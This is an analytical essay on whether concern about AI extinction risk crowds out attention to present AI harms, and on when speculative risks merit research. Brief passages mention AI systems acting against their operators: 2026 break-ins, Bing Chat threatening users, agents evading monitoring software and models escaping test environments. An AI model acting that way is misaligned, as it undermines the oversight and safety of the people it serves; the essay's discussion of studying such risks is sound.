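In late 2023, after a spring of constant news coverage about extinction, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum set out to test the argument with data. Its author disclosed working in AI governance and being closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics.

The post used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, including algorithmic bias and several well-known critics of the industry. The effect was indistinguishable from zero for ten topics, positive for the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily Bender, and negative for copyright and "AI ethics". The post's summary mentions only copyright as a possible exception, though the effect on "AI ethics" was small. The estimates assume that no unmeasured factor influenced interest in both existential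 risk and the other topic, which the author admitted was not true.

The other evidence pointed much the same way. At least three critics gained Twitter followers unusually fast during or just after the surge. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". However, three of the four roundtables on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November covered subjects related to existential risk. The organizers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to address present harms.

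The author called each kind of evidence weak by itself and warned that foundations can take longer than a few months to change their priorities. That warning was fair in 2023, but the later record on grants and laws is more informative than the original post. Nobody seems to have repeated the search analysis, even after Coxon's resignation provided a much larger surge to study.

### What headlines about extinction do to readers

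Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the argument by experiment in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 different people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a few lines of text under it. A second group read five about present harms and a third read five about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would see different subjects but similar writing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing present harms, existential risks and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how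 significant each would be if it happened.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
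|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

The correction in the last column matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

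Only one of the seven results supports the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they happened. The drop of 0.42 points just misses significance after correction, but it shouldn't be ignored. However, when a larger sample answered the same question in the third experiment, there was a small rise. The published p-value for that rise implies a margin of error of about ±0.29 points, so a fall of 0.1 points could have gone undetected, but probably not one of 0.4.

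People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The best-supported conclusion is that attention to speculative risks doesn't affect the public's concern about documented harms, though the first experiment found weak evidence that attention to each may increase concern about the other.

The study's title is broader than its evidence, though. Participants could rate every harm highly, so they didn't have to divide a limited amount of concern between them. Giving each person $100 to split between charities would have tested the distraction argument more directly. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor substitute for seeing years of coverage. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does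 not "automatically" take attention from present ones.

Above all, the participants were members of the public. A reader can worry about both bias and extinction, but an editor with one free page has to choose which to cover. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against speculative risks distracting individuals from documented harms, but do not show what happens to agendas, funding and regulation.

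The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, responded to the study by saying publicly that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He no longer believed the institutional version either, because he had seen safety and ethics campaigners benefit from each other's work since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

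### Laws and company rules

No one has shown that the number of bills on fraud, bias or privacy fell after legislators took up extinction risk, which would be the strongest evidence of crowding out among them. Privacy and unreliable performance are among the risks that appear most often in the policy documents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative mapped.

Legislators have nevertheless become more interested in catastrophic risk since 2023. A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a law aimed at developers of the most advanced models, and New York adopted one on the same subject. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites both laws as signs that AI safety has drawn politicians away from current harms to the public. But the laws show only that the two states added rules on catastrophic risk, not that they did less about other harms. To find out whether they did, someone could count bills on deepfakes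 and hiring software in each state before and after its law passed, and compare the counts with those in states that passed no such law.

Silva makes a better case about the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. These documents set out which dangerous abilities in a model would require the company to add safeguards. Most cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not discrimination. If a company found that its model gave Black users worse housing advice, such a framework would not require it to act. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere are exceptions, since both include discrimination in some form.

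This is a real gap, and it matters more as governments start to require such frameworks. It is less clear whether fear of extinction caused it. For that to be true, discrimination would have to have been included in rules like these, or about to be, before catastrophic risk displaced it. Companies may also deal with discrimination elsewhere. For instance, developers who describe risks in their model cards often mention it, but a model card warns users and doesn't oblige anyone to fix the fault.

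Attention to speculative risks and attention to documented harms may also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage AI does today could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For example, a country where nobody trusts official information would cope badly with a pandemic. Anyone persuaded by this has a reason to help campaigners against misinformation, even if they care only about preventing catastrophes.

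Some campaigners from the two sides work together. The Pro-Human AI Coalition includes more than 50 organizations that want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and one of its co-founders, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Their cooperation doesn't prove that either side gets more laws passed. Some people who fear extinction make the distraction argument in reverse, complaining that the quarrel over AI ethics has turned politicians against the word "safety".

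The record on domestic legislation suggests that attention to speculative risks and attention to documented harms coexist and give each other some support, rather than one crowding out the other. Crowding out is more likely at international summits, because a two-day meeting has a fixed agenda, and existential risk took up most of it in 2023.

### What researchers publish

Silva's main contribution is a count of research papers, made with the researcher Serena Oduro. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on titles and abstracts. "Ethics" meant research on harm that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. "Safety" meant research on controlling, understanding or securing highly capable systems.

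| Papers | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 | 4.1 times |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |

Ethics and safety both grew as a share of conference papers. Safety grew more and overtook ethics in 2025, which Silva presents as part of safety's rise to dominance. Together the two fields gained about seven percentage points, and the share of papers on neither subject, such as work on making models faster or more accurate, fell by the same amount.

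Ethics did less well at the seven conferences in the sample that cover machine learning and language processing, where its share fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025. That is at most about half a percentage point below its 2020 share, because even if every ethics paper of 2020 had appeared at those seven conferences, they would have made up only 4.7% of the papers there. Any larger drop must have started from a peak between those years.

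These numbers are evidence against crowding out, but they can't exclude it. Ethics research might have grown tenfold if safety had not attracted so many students and jobs. Tracing a few hundred people who had published on fairness by 2020, to see how many moved to safety and why, would be more informative than another count of papers.

Other evidence suggests that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly ignore each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers from both fields and found that 95.4% did not engage seriously with the other field. Only 59 tried to combine the two approaches, and 32 attacked the other field's whole approach. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over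 80% of collaborations stay within one field.

Some of this separation is ordinary specialization. A paper on racial bias in mortgage decisions has no reason to discuss a rogue superintelligence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also drew their ethics papers from two specialist conferences and many of their safety papers from laboratories known for that work, so their sample favored researchers who were likely to keep apart. Even so, they found that both fields work on some of the same problems, including models that nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks and the question of whose values an AI should follow. The divide is more likely to make researchers duplicate work than abandon it.

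For researchers, then, "no effect" is the best-supported outcome, at least for the amount of research on documented harms.

### Is safety research about extinction?

Hardly any of the safety research at these conferences is about catastrophe, though the distraction argument depends on people who worry about catastrophe spending their time studying it. Silva found that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. Another 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

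A similar count, covering three of these conferences into 2026, found that about 4% of safety papers were on the same four topics. It used a closely related language model, so the two counts are only partly independent. Both leave out preprints, blog posts and company reports, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. The true share is therefore probably higher, but the pattern fits the streetlight effect, in which researchers study what they can measure now even if they entered the field because of a danger they can't observe.

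This weakens the complaint that safety researchers work on science fiction, but it doesn't mean that they are helping people whom AI harms today. Only 11% of the safety papers had even one sentence in the abstract that mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva's definitions explain part of this, because they put most work on social bias in the ethics category. But race wasn't a substantial topic in any of the 91 safety papers that tested models for harm and trustworthiness, so the definitions don't explain all of it.

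Some methods meant to make models safer have caused harm. Several ethics papers in Silva's collection found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English and can misclassify their ordinary sentences as abuse. Researchers might have caught this sooner if the fields had been in better contact.

Counts of staff are much rougher than counts of papers. One volunteer estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organizations in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The estimate leaves out many university researchers and includes 30 people at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on present harms. No comparable count exists of people working on those harms, so nobody can say which group is larger or growing faster.

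### Does money follow the discussion?

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list compiled in mid-2026, gives figures for the main charitable funders of AI safety. They add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice. The 2026 estimate for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, for example, is double what it directed in the first half of the year. The total also covers work on risks other than extinction. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the 2026 figure, and its interests in this area include cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

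Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of these funders. It began supporting AI safety in 2015, long before the subject was popular. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The letter attributes the increase to more capable models, which made safety experiments more practical and so created more work worth funding. Funders naturally describe their own decisions as reasonable, but the timing fits this explanation. If money simply followed public discussion, the big increase should have come soon after the spring of 2023.

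The letter also warned that Coefficient's spending on AI might not rise dramatically in 2026, but it probably has risen. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) mentions a single grant of $160 million, more than Coefficient spent on all technical safety research the year before. The bulletin's forecast of $1.8 billion also predates Coxon's post, so the surge of public interest can't explain the forecast.

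Money for present harms has grown as well. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million without giving a timetable. In October 2025, Humanity AI, an initiative co-chaired by Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, labor, security and the arts (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*; Omidyar Network, 2025).

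The initiative's shared fund has started slowly. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes $8 million for a first group of organizations and $10 million for a later open call. Humanity AI (2026) launched that call in September for projects led by local communities.

The gap between the $550 million a year for safety and the $100 million a year for present harms doesn't show crowding out, because the two figures aren't comparable. The first covers about a dozen funders, while the second covers one initiative, whose members also give money outside it, and neither includes governments or companies. The two sets of donors also don't overlap, since none of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI appears in the bulletin. Coefficient was never likely to fund the Algorithmic Justice League, and Ford hasn't moved its money to research on rogue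 AI. The two causes are more likely to compete for new donors, especially people who got rich from the AI boom and haven't yet chosen a cause.

Funding can also lead to discussion. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was paying for coverage of AI. The $10 million is under 2% of what safety funders gave in 2025, but it could pay for a lot of reporting. Its effect on coverage of documented harms will depend on what the reporters would otherwise have covered. A newspaper that uses a grant to hire a new reporter keeps its existing coverage, while one that moves its only fraud reporter to the AI desk has less time to cover fraud, unless she continues to report on voice-cloning scams.

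## When does a risk deserve study before there is evidence of it?

People can respond to a risk with little evidence by discussing it, researching it or paying for precautions against it. A newspaper column costs almost nothing, a research programme costs millions and a worldwide ban on new AI models would cost far more. It makes sense to demand more support for the more expensive responses. The argument over AI often fails to separate them, as though anyone who takes extinction seriously enough to study it must also want a ban.

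Of the possible responses to a risk, discussion needs the least evidence. If someone describes a risk scenario step by step, others can look for the weak step, which is useful even if the scenario turns out to be impossible. People are also entitled to hear about dangers that others may be creating for them. Residents near a planned chemical plant, for example, can reasonably ask what would happen if a tank leaked, even though none has.

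Research needs a question that somebody can answer and a decision that the answer might change. Supporters of a precaution must also show that it would probably work and that it would prevent more harm than it causes.

### What a test is worth

Research can be worth paying for when a precaution is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a danger has a 5% chance of being real and would cause 1,000 units of harm if it is. A precaution costs 100 units and would reduce that harm to 200 units. A government can take the precaution now, do nothing, or first run a test that always gives the right answer in time to act.

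| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution now | 100 + 5% × 200 | 110 |
| Do nothing | 5% × 1,000 | 50 |
| Test first and act only if the danger is real | 5% × (100 + 200) | 15, plus the price of the test |

Doing nothing has a lower expected cost than acting now. But testing first cuts that cost from 50 to 15, so the government should pay up to 35 units for the test. Economists call this amount the *value of information*. A sceptic is right that a 5% chance doesn't justify the precaution in this example, but it can still justify studying the danger.

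The precaution costs 100 units whether or not the danger is real and saves 800 if it is, so it is worth taking once the probability of a real danger exceeds 12.5%. Real tests make mistakes, and an imperfect test has value only if some result would move the probability across that threshold. If the test detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, an alarm raises the probability from 5% to about 30%. The government would then act, so the test is worth about 18 units. If the false alarm rate is 40%, an alarm raises the probability to only about 9.5%. The government would do nothing whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to it.

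Even a question that changes somebody's mind a great deal can have no value for a decision. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, the answer to a question would move a forecaster's estimate from 25% to either 6.2% or 29.7%. If she would support a pause in AI development at any risk above 10%, the answer determines whether she should support one. If her threshold is 1%, she will support a pause whatever the answer is.

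Research is also useless if nobody with the power to act would listen, or if the answer comes too late to prevent the harm. For example, building a superintelligent AI to test whether it would kill everyone would reveal the danger too late.

Very large stakes change which research is most valuable. If the harm is 1,000,000 units and everything else stays the same, taking the precaution now has an expected loss of 10,100, compared with 50,000 for doing nothing, so the government should act at once. A perfect test is now worth only 95 units, because its only benefit is avoiding the precaution if the danger isn't real. But research that improved the precaution to remove 90% of the harm instead of 80% would be worth 5,000 units.

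People who already put the chance of extinction at several percent should therefore care much more about how to control AI than about whether the risk is real. Someone who puts it at 0.01% should care more about whether the risk is real, because they wouldn't take the precaution yet but would value a perfect test at about 80 units. The two could want to fund different studies even if they agreed on all the arithmetic.

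### Precaution without probabilities

All these calculations start with a probability, and for many AI risks nobody has a good estimate. Economists call it *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, when people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped name the availability cascade, discusses this problem in *‘We simply do not know’* and mentions AI as a possible case.

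The best-known rule for such cases is the *precautionary principle*. Its weak form, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong form, in the Wingspread Statement issued by a group of scientists, officials and activists in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a dilemma that critics raise. They argue that the weak form is true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking care, and that the strong form contradicts itself, because precautions can also do harm.

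Loss of control is a good scenario for comparing versions of the principle, because people have proposed both drastic and cheap precautions against it. These range from a worldwide ban on training more capable models to sealing test environments properly and requiring companies to report any model that gets out.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from *maximin*, the rule that you should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As Steel summarizes Gardiner's proposal, the rule applies only if four conditions hold:

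- nobody knows anything about the probabilities;
- the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe;
- it costs very little;
- every alternative might end in catastrophe.

A ban that every country obeyed might meet the second condition, but it would clearly fail the third. Sealed test environments meet the third but fail the second, since a model could escape its operators' control after release. Gardiner's rule therefore recommends neither. This supports Steel's criticism that any decision meeting the conditions is already easy, so the rule gives little help with harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a central rule and argues that a few practices from navigation better match people's intuitions about precaution.

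Others apply maximin without all of Gardiner's restrictions. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs this approach. But maximin compares only worst cases, so it would favour a ban that made the worst case slightly less bad even if the ban also prevented a cure for malaria.

The most influential objection to the strong principle is that every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the principle therefore "leads in no direction at all". A ban on AI training, for example, could delay new medicines and better defences against hackers, and it might leave the field to developers who ignore the ban. A government that strictly followed the strong principle could therefore neither adopt the ban nor reject it.

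Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they dwell on how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. A reader who has just pictured drones hunting down the last survivors probably isn't thinking about a patient who would have received a new drug two years earlier.

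Sunstein accepts that even a small chance of disaster can justify spending money, as it does with terrorism, so he only partly supports the people who sometimes cite him against regulating AI for extinction risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper arguing that states have a duty to regulate AI, points out that his later book *Laws of Fear* supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". Under this principle, when nobody can estimate the probability of a potential catastrophe, regulators should leave a large margin of safety and choose the least costly means of doing so.

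Steel replies to the charge of contradiction with two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that we should prefer the cheaper of the precautions that pass this check.

A government might adopt the version "prevent any plausible threat of serious harm". A ban on AI training fails the consistency check, because delaying medicines is also a plausible threat of serious harm. If the government considers only threats of permanent loss of human control, delayed medicines no longer count against the ban, and it may pass. It would still fail if it left the technology to reckless developers, since that could increase the risk of losing control. Sealed test environments and incident reports pass under either version and are much less burdensome.

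This is the most useful of the three approaches because it supports cheap measures right away without forbidding every measure. Its weakness is that its advice depends heavily on how serious a harm must be before the principle applies. Steel lets that threshold vary from case to case, so two governments could both follow him and still disagree about the ban.

Every version also needs a lower limit on what counts as a threat. According to the philosopher Hopster, scholars who disagree about almost everything else accept that precaution requires a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy. But it can be hard to tell whether a risk meets that standard. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) examines a rule under which people should take low-cost measures to protect any AI with a significant probability of being sentient. People can't confidently decide whether the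 rule applies to a system if they can't tell whether its probability of being sentient is high enough to count as significant.

Loss of control is an easier case. Since the break-ins of 2026, it has been hard to dismiss the idea of AI acting against its operators' wishes as fantasy. The later steps to extinction are still disputed, so the lower limit is less useful for deciding whether they deserve study.

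Courts have not settled how much the principle demands either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that AI developers should have to prove their products safe before selling them, because they know those products best. It concedes that this reading lacks enough international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach doesn't automatically reverse the burden of proof. A more modest reading has better legal support. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges said that a government could rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. On that reading, a country could restrict AI while experts still disagreed, but would not have to.

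### Should governments wait for evidence?

AI can advance quickly and unexpectedly, so governments often have to decide whether to act before anyone has studied the effects. The *International AI Safety Report* named this problem the *evidence dilemma*. If governments act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that bad measures can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the dilemma as a starting point for its advice.

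The problem is older than AI. During the 1991 climate negotiations, when the science was less settled than it is now, Vanuatu's ambassador said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why small island states could not wait for conclusive proof.

In the worked example, the solution was to pay for the test. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes something similar for governments. It distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring packets to list their contents is process regulation. The paper argues that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to hurry with process regulation, because process rules produce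 evidence.

They list 15 such measures. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, let outsiders assess the risks, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government institute to study AI.

Casper and colleagues think governments that just wait for evidence will get a skewed picture of the risks. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation of its cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, in case the documents turn up in court. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and those flights had made it easier for engineers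 to neglect the warnings.

They also compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics. The comparison fits extinction less well than they suggest, because tobacco companies cast doubt on deaths that doctors could already count, while human extinction has no past cases to count. It fits loss of control better, because companies hold the relevant records. Anthropic searched its records for break-ins, but a company could avoid having anything to disclose by not searching.

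Opponents of early regulation also have a reasonable worry. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to hold off on new rules until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing computers. That is the right thing to measure before restricting a model. If a would-be poisoner can get the same instructions from a search engine, blocking the chatbot from giving them protects nobody. But someone has to measure marginal risk, so Casado's standard supports studies and reporting rules as much as it supports delay.

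In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments. Casper and colleagues called the group's plan for gathering that evidence too vague to work, and complained that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed ties to industry.

A year later the same 17 people, with three others, published a more concrete plan and listed many of their industry ties. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith, because companies' terms of service can expose them to bans or lawsuits. They also recommended if-then rules. For instance, a government might announce that if a trial shows AI making beginners much better at growing viruses, companies must restrict that ability. People who disagree about whether or when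 a trial will show this could still support the rule.

By 2025, the two camps wanted many of the same things. They still disagree mostly about whether to limit what developers may build or release before the evidence comes in. Process rules do impose a burden, but Casper and colleagues argue that it is light because the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work. However, if a regulator lacks the staff to read the reports, they are no more useful than a test whose result the government ignores.

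### Are extinction probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no estimate of the chance of extinction is good enough to settle the question of restrictions, although some people would use one for that. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones should occur and physics to estimate the damage. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and they disagree widely. In the 2022 forecasting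 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

Forecasters can exaggerate tiny risks and still keep an excellent record, so a good record is not enough reason to trust their estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. Both always know the true probability, but one never gives an answer below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be confident which of them is better.

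The number of forecasts needed falls quickly as the exaggeration grows. By the same formula, a few hundred forecasts would be enough to identify a forecaster who never went below 25%. The argument is strongest against anyone who claims to know whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. It is weaker against a claim of 25%, although a record on elections or chip prices would still be little evidence of how well someone forecasts extinction.

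Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts, if they had to trust either. The tournament's first results don't support that preference, since the two groups have been about equally accurate overall.

Their political argument doesn't depend on the mathematics. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that "some forecasters put the risk at 10%" is a poor reason to give a company that has to stop releasing its models openly. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

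A reader who commented on the essay questioned how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also wanted policies that work well if the risk is high as well as if it is low. This is a good reply. A policy that helps in every case is easy to choose, but some precautions are worth taking only if the danger is large, and a government that considers only the easy choices will never adopt those precautions.

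People who refuse to name a probability also rely on one. In the worked example, a government that turns down the precaution is acting as though the chance of a real danger were below 12.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor also imply a number. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her 15% estimate optimistic, they remarked that it was about a thousand times too high to be called that, which puts their own limit for optimism near 0.015%.

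Another reader's comment raises a more serious difficulty with using these numbers. A government needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, and it can't learn that from a probability of doom. In the worked example, that reduction is the 80%, which matters as much as the 5%. With asteroids, we can estimate the danger if nobody does anything, then estimate how much a deflection mission would help. With AI, it is unclear what "nobody does anything" would mean, because companies try to make their models follow instructions just to sell them.

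The estimates are too weak to justify a burdensome restriction without other support, but they are good enough to justify research, because research is worthwhile at much lower probabilities and limits people's freedom very little.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Multiplying a probability by a loss can give absurd results when the loss is vast. Yudkowsky named the problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to repay you many times over by magic. If you think there is one chance in a trillion that he can do it, he promises a thousand trillion times what the wallet holds. However small a probability you choose, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

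Narayanan and Kapoor see the same flaw in arguments about extinction and compare them to Pascal's wager, which holds that any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The extinction argument is that if extinction means losing everyone who might ever live, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs all the fraud in the world. They are right to distrust that argument.

But the case for taking extinction seriously doesn't have to rest on a tiny probability. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%, which is small but not tiny. Multiplied by the eight billion people now alive, it comes to about 30 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. The estimate may be wrong, but nobody chose it to make the expected death toll large.

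Pascal's mugging is more likely to become a problem again when somebody asks for money. Suppose a $1 billion programme would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. It would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each, which is much less than most rich governments are willing to pay. If it would lower the chance by only one in a billion, the cost would rise to $125 million a life, which is a terrible use of the money. No study can tell these two effects apart, so a fundraiser can pick whichever one favours the programme.

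The philosopher David Thorstad questions the size of the loss. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he considers a simple world in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise that to five. If the risk is 1%, the future is worth 99 centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise that to 100. The gain is one century either way, because people who survive this century still face the risk in every later one. Saving humanity now has astronomical value only if the risk then falls to almost nothing and stays there.

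Many people who fear AI believe that it would, for example because a well-controlled superintelligence could protect us from everything else. Thorstad answers that they need evidence for this as well. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he similarly considers it an extraordinary claim, needing extraordinary evidence, that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate. He doubts this partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and because one slow step can hold up a whole process.

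Thorstad's standard is fair for anyone whose argument relies on trillions of future lives or who wants a worldwide ban. It would be too strict as a condition for research, because nobody could gather the evidence he asks for without studying the question first. For example, researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research by comparing how long similar projects take with and without it. Much is also at stake in his model, because one century of human life is worth a great deal even if nothing follows it.

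Asking whether a risk can be studied is also a practical way to tell a real risk from a Pascal's mugging. You can't investigate the mugger's claim to have magic powers, and some other magician is just as likely to punish you for giving in to him. People who worry about losing control of AI can say what they would test, such as whether an AI agent gets past the software that monitors it, and what result would reassure them.

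### When is heavy attention worth it?

Heavy attention to a risk with little evidence makes sense if the loss would be great, somebody has described a realistic way it could happen, research on it could change what people do, and waiting for the first case would be dangerous. If early cases would be small and easy to recover from, people can safely wait for them.

The danger that AI will help beginners make biological weapons meets all of these conditions. An epidemic could kill millions, and the laboratory steps are well understood. Repeating the 153-person trial with current models and many more participants could help governments decide whether to restrict those models. An attack would also provide evidence, but only after people had died.

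Loss of control also deserves study before there is evidence of it, especially through work on monitoring AI agents and shutting them down. The case for studying extinction early is mixed. No loss could be greater, and researchers can't wait for it to happen first, but they have few ways to study the final steps. They would do better to study the earlier ones, such as whether an AI could get control of physical systems and keep them running without human help.

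Attention to a risk is wasted if no finding would change what anyone does. Another survey asking the same researchers for their P(doom), without any new reasons, will rarely affect a decision. Further debate is also wasteful once there is enough reason to take an easy precaution. A company that spends a year debating whether its models would try to escape should use the first week to check that its test environment has no route to the internet. If the debate also takes a reporter's time or a committee hearing away from a documented harm, that loss should count against it.

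Research has diminishing returns, even on a worthwhile subject. The first careful paper on a scenario may expose a missing step in it, but after hundreds more, a new paper probably repeats an argument its readers already know. Ten good papers on the neglected question of how AI systems might fail together would probably teach us more than another hundred on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.
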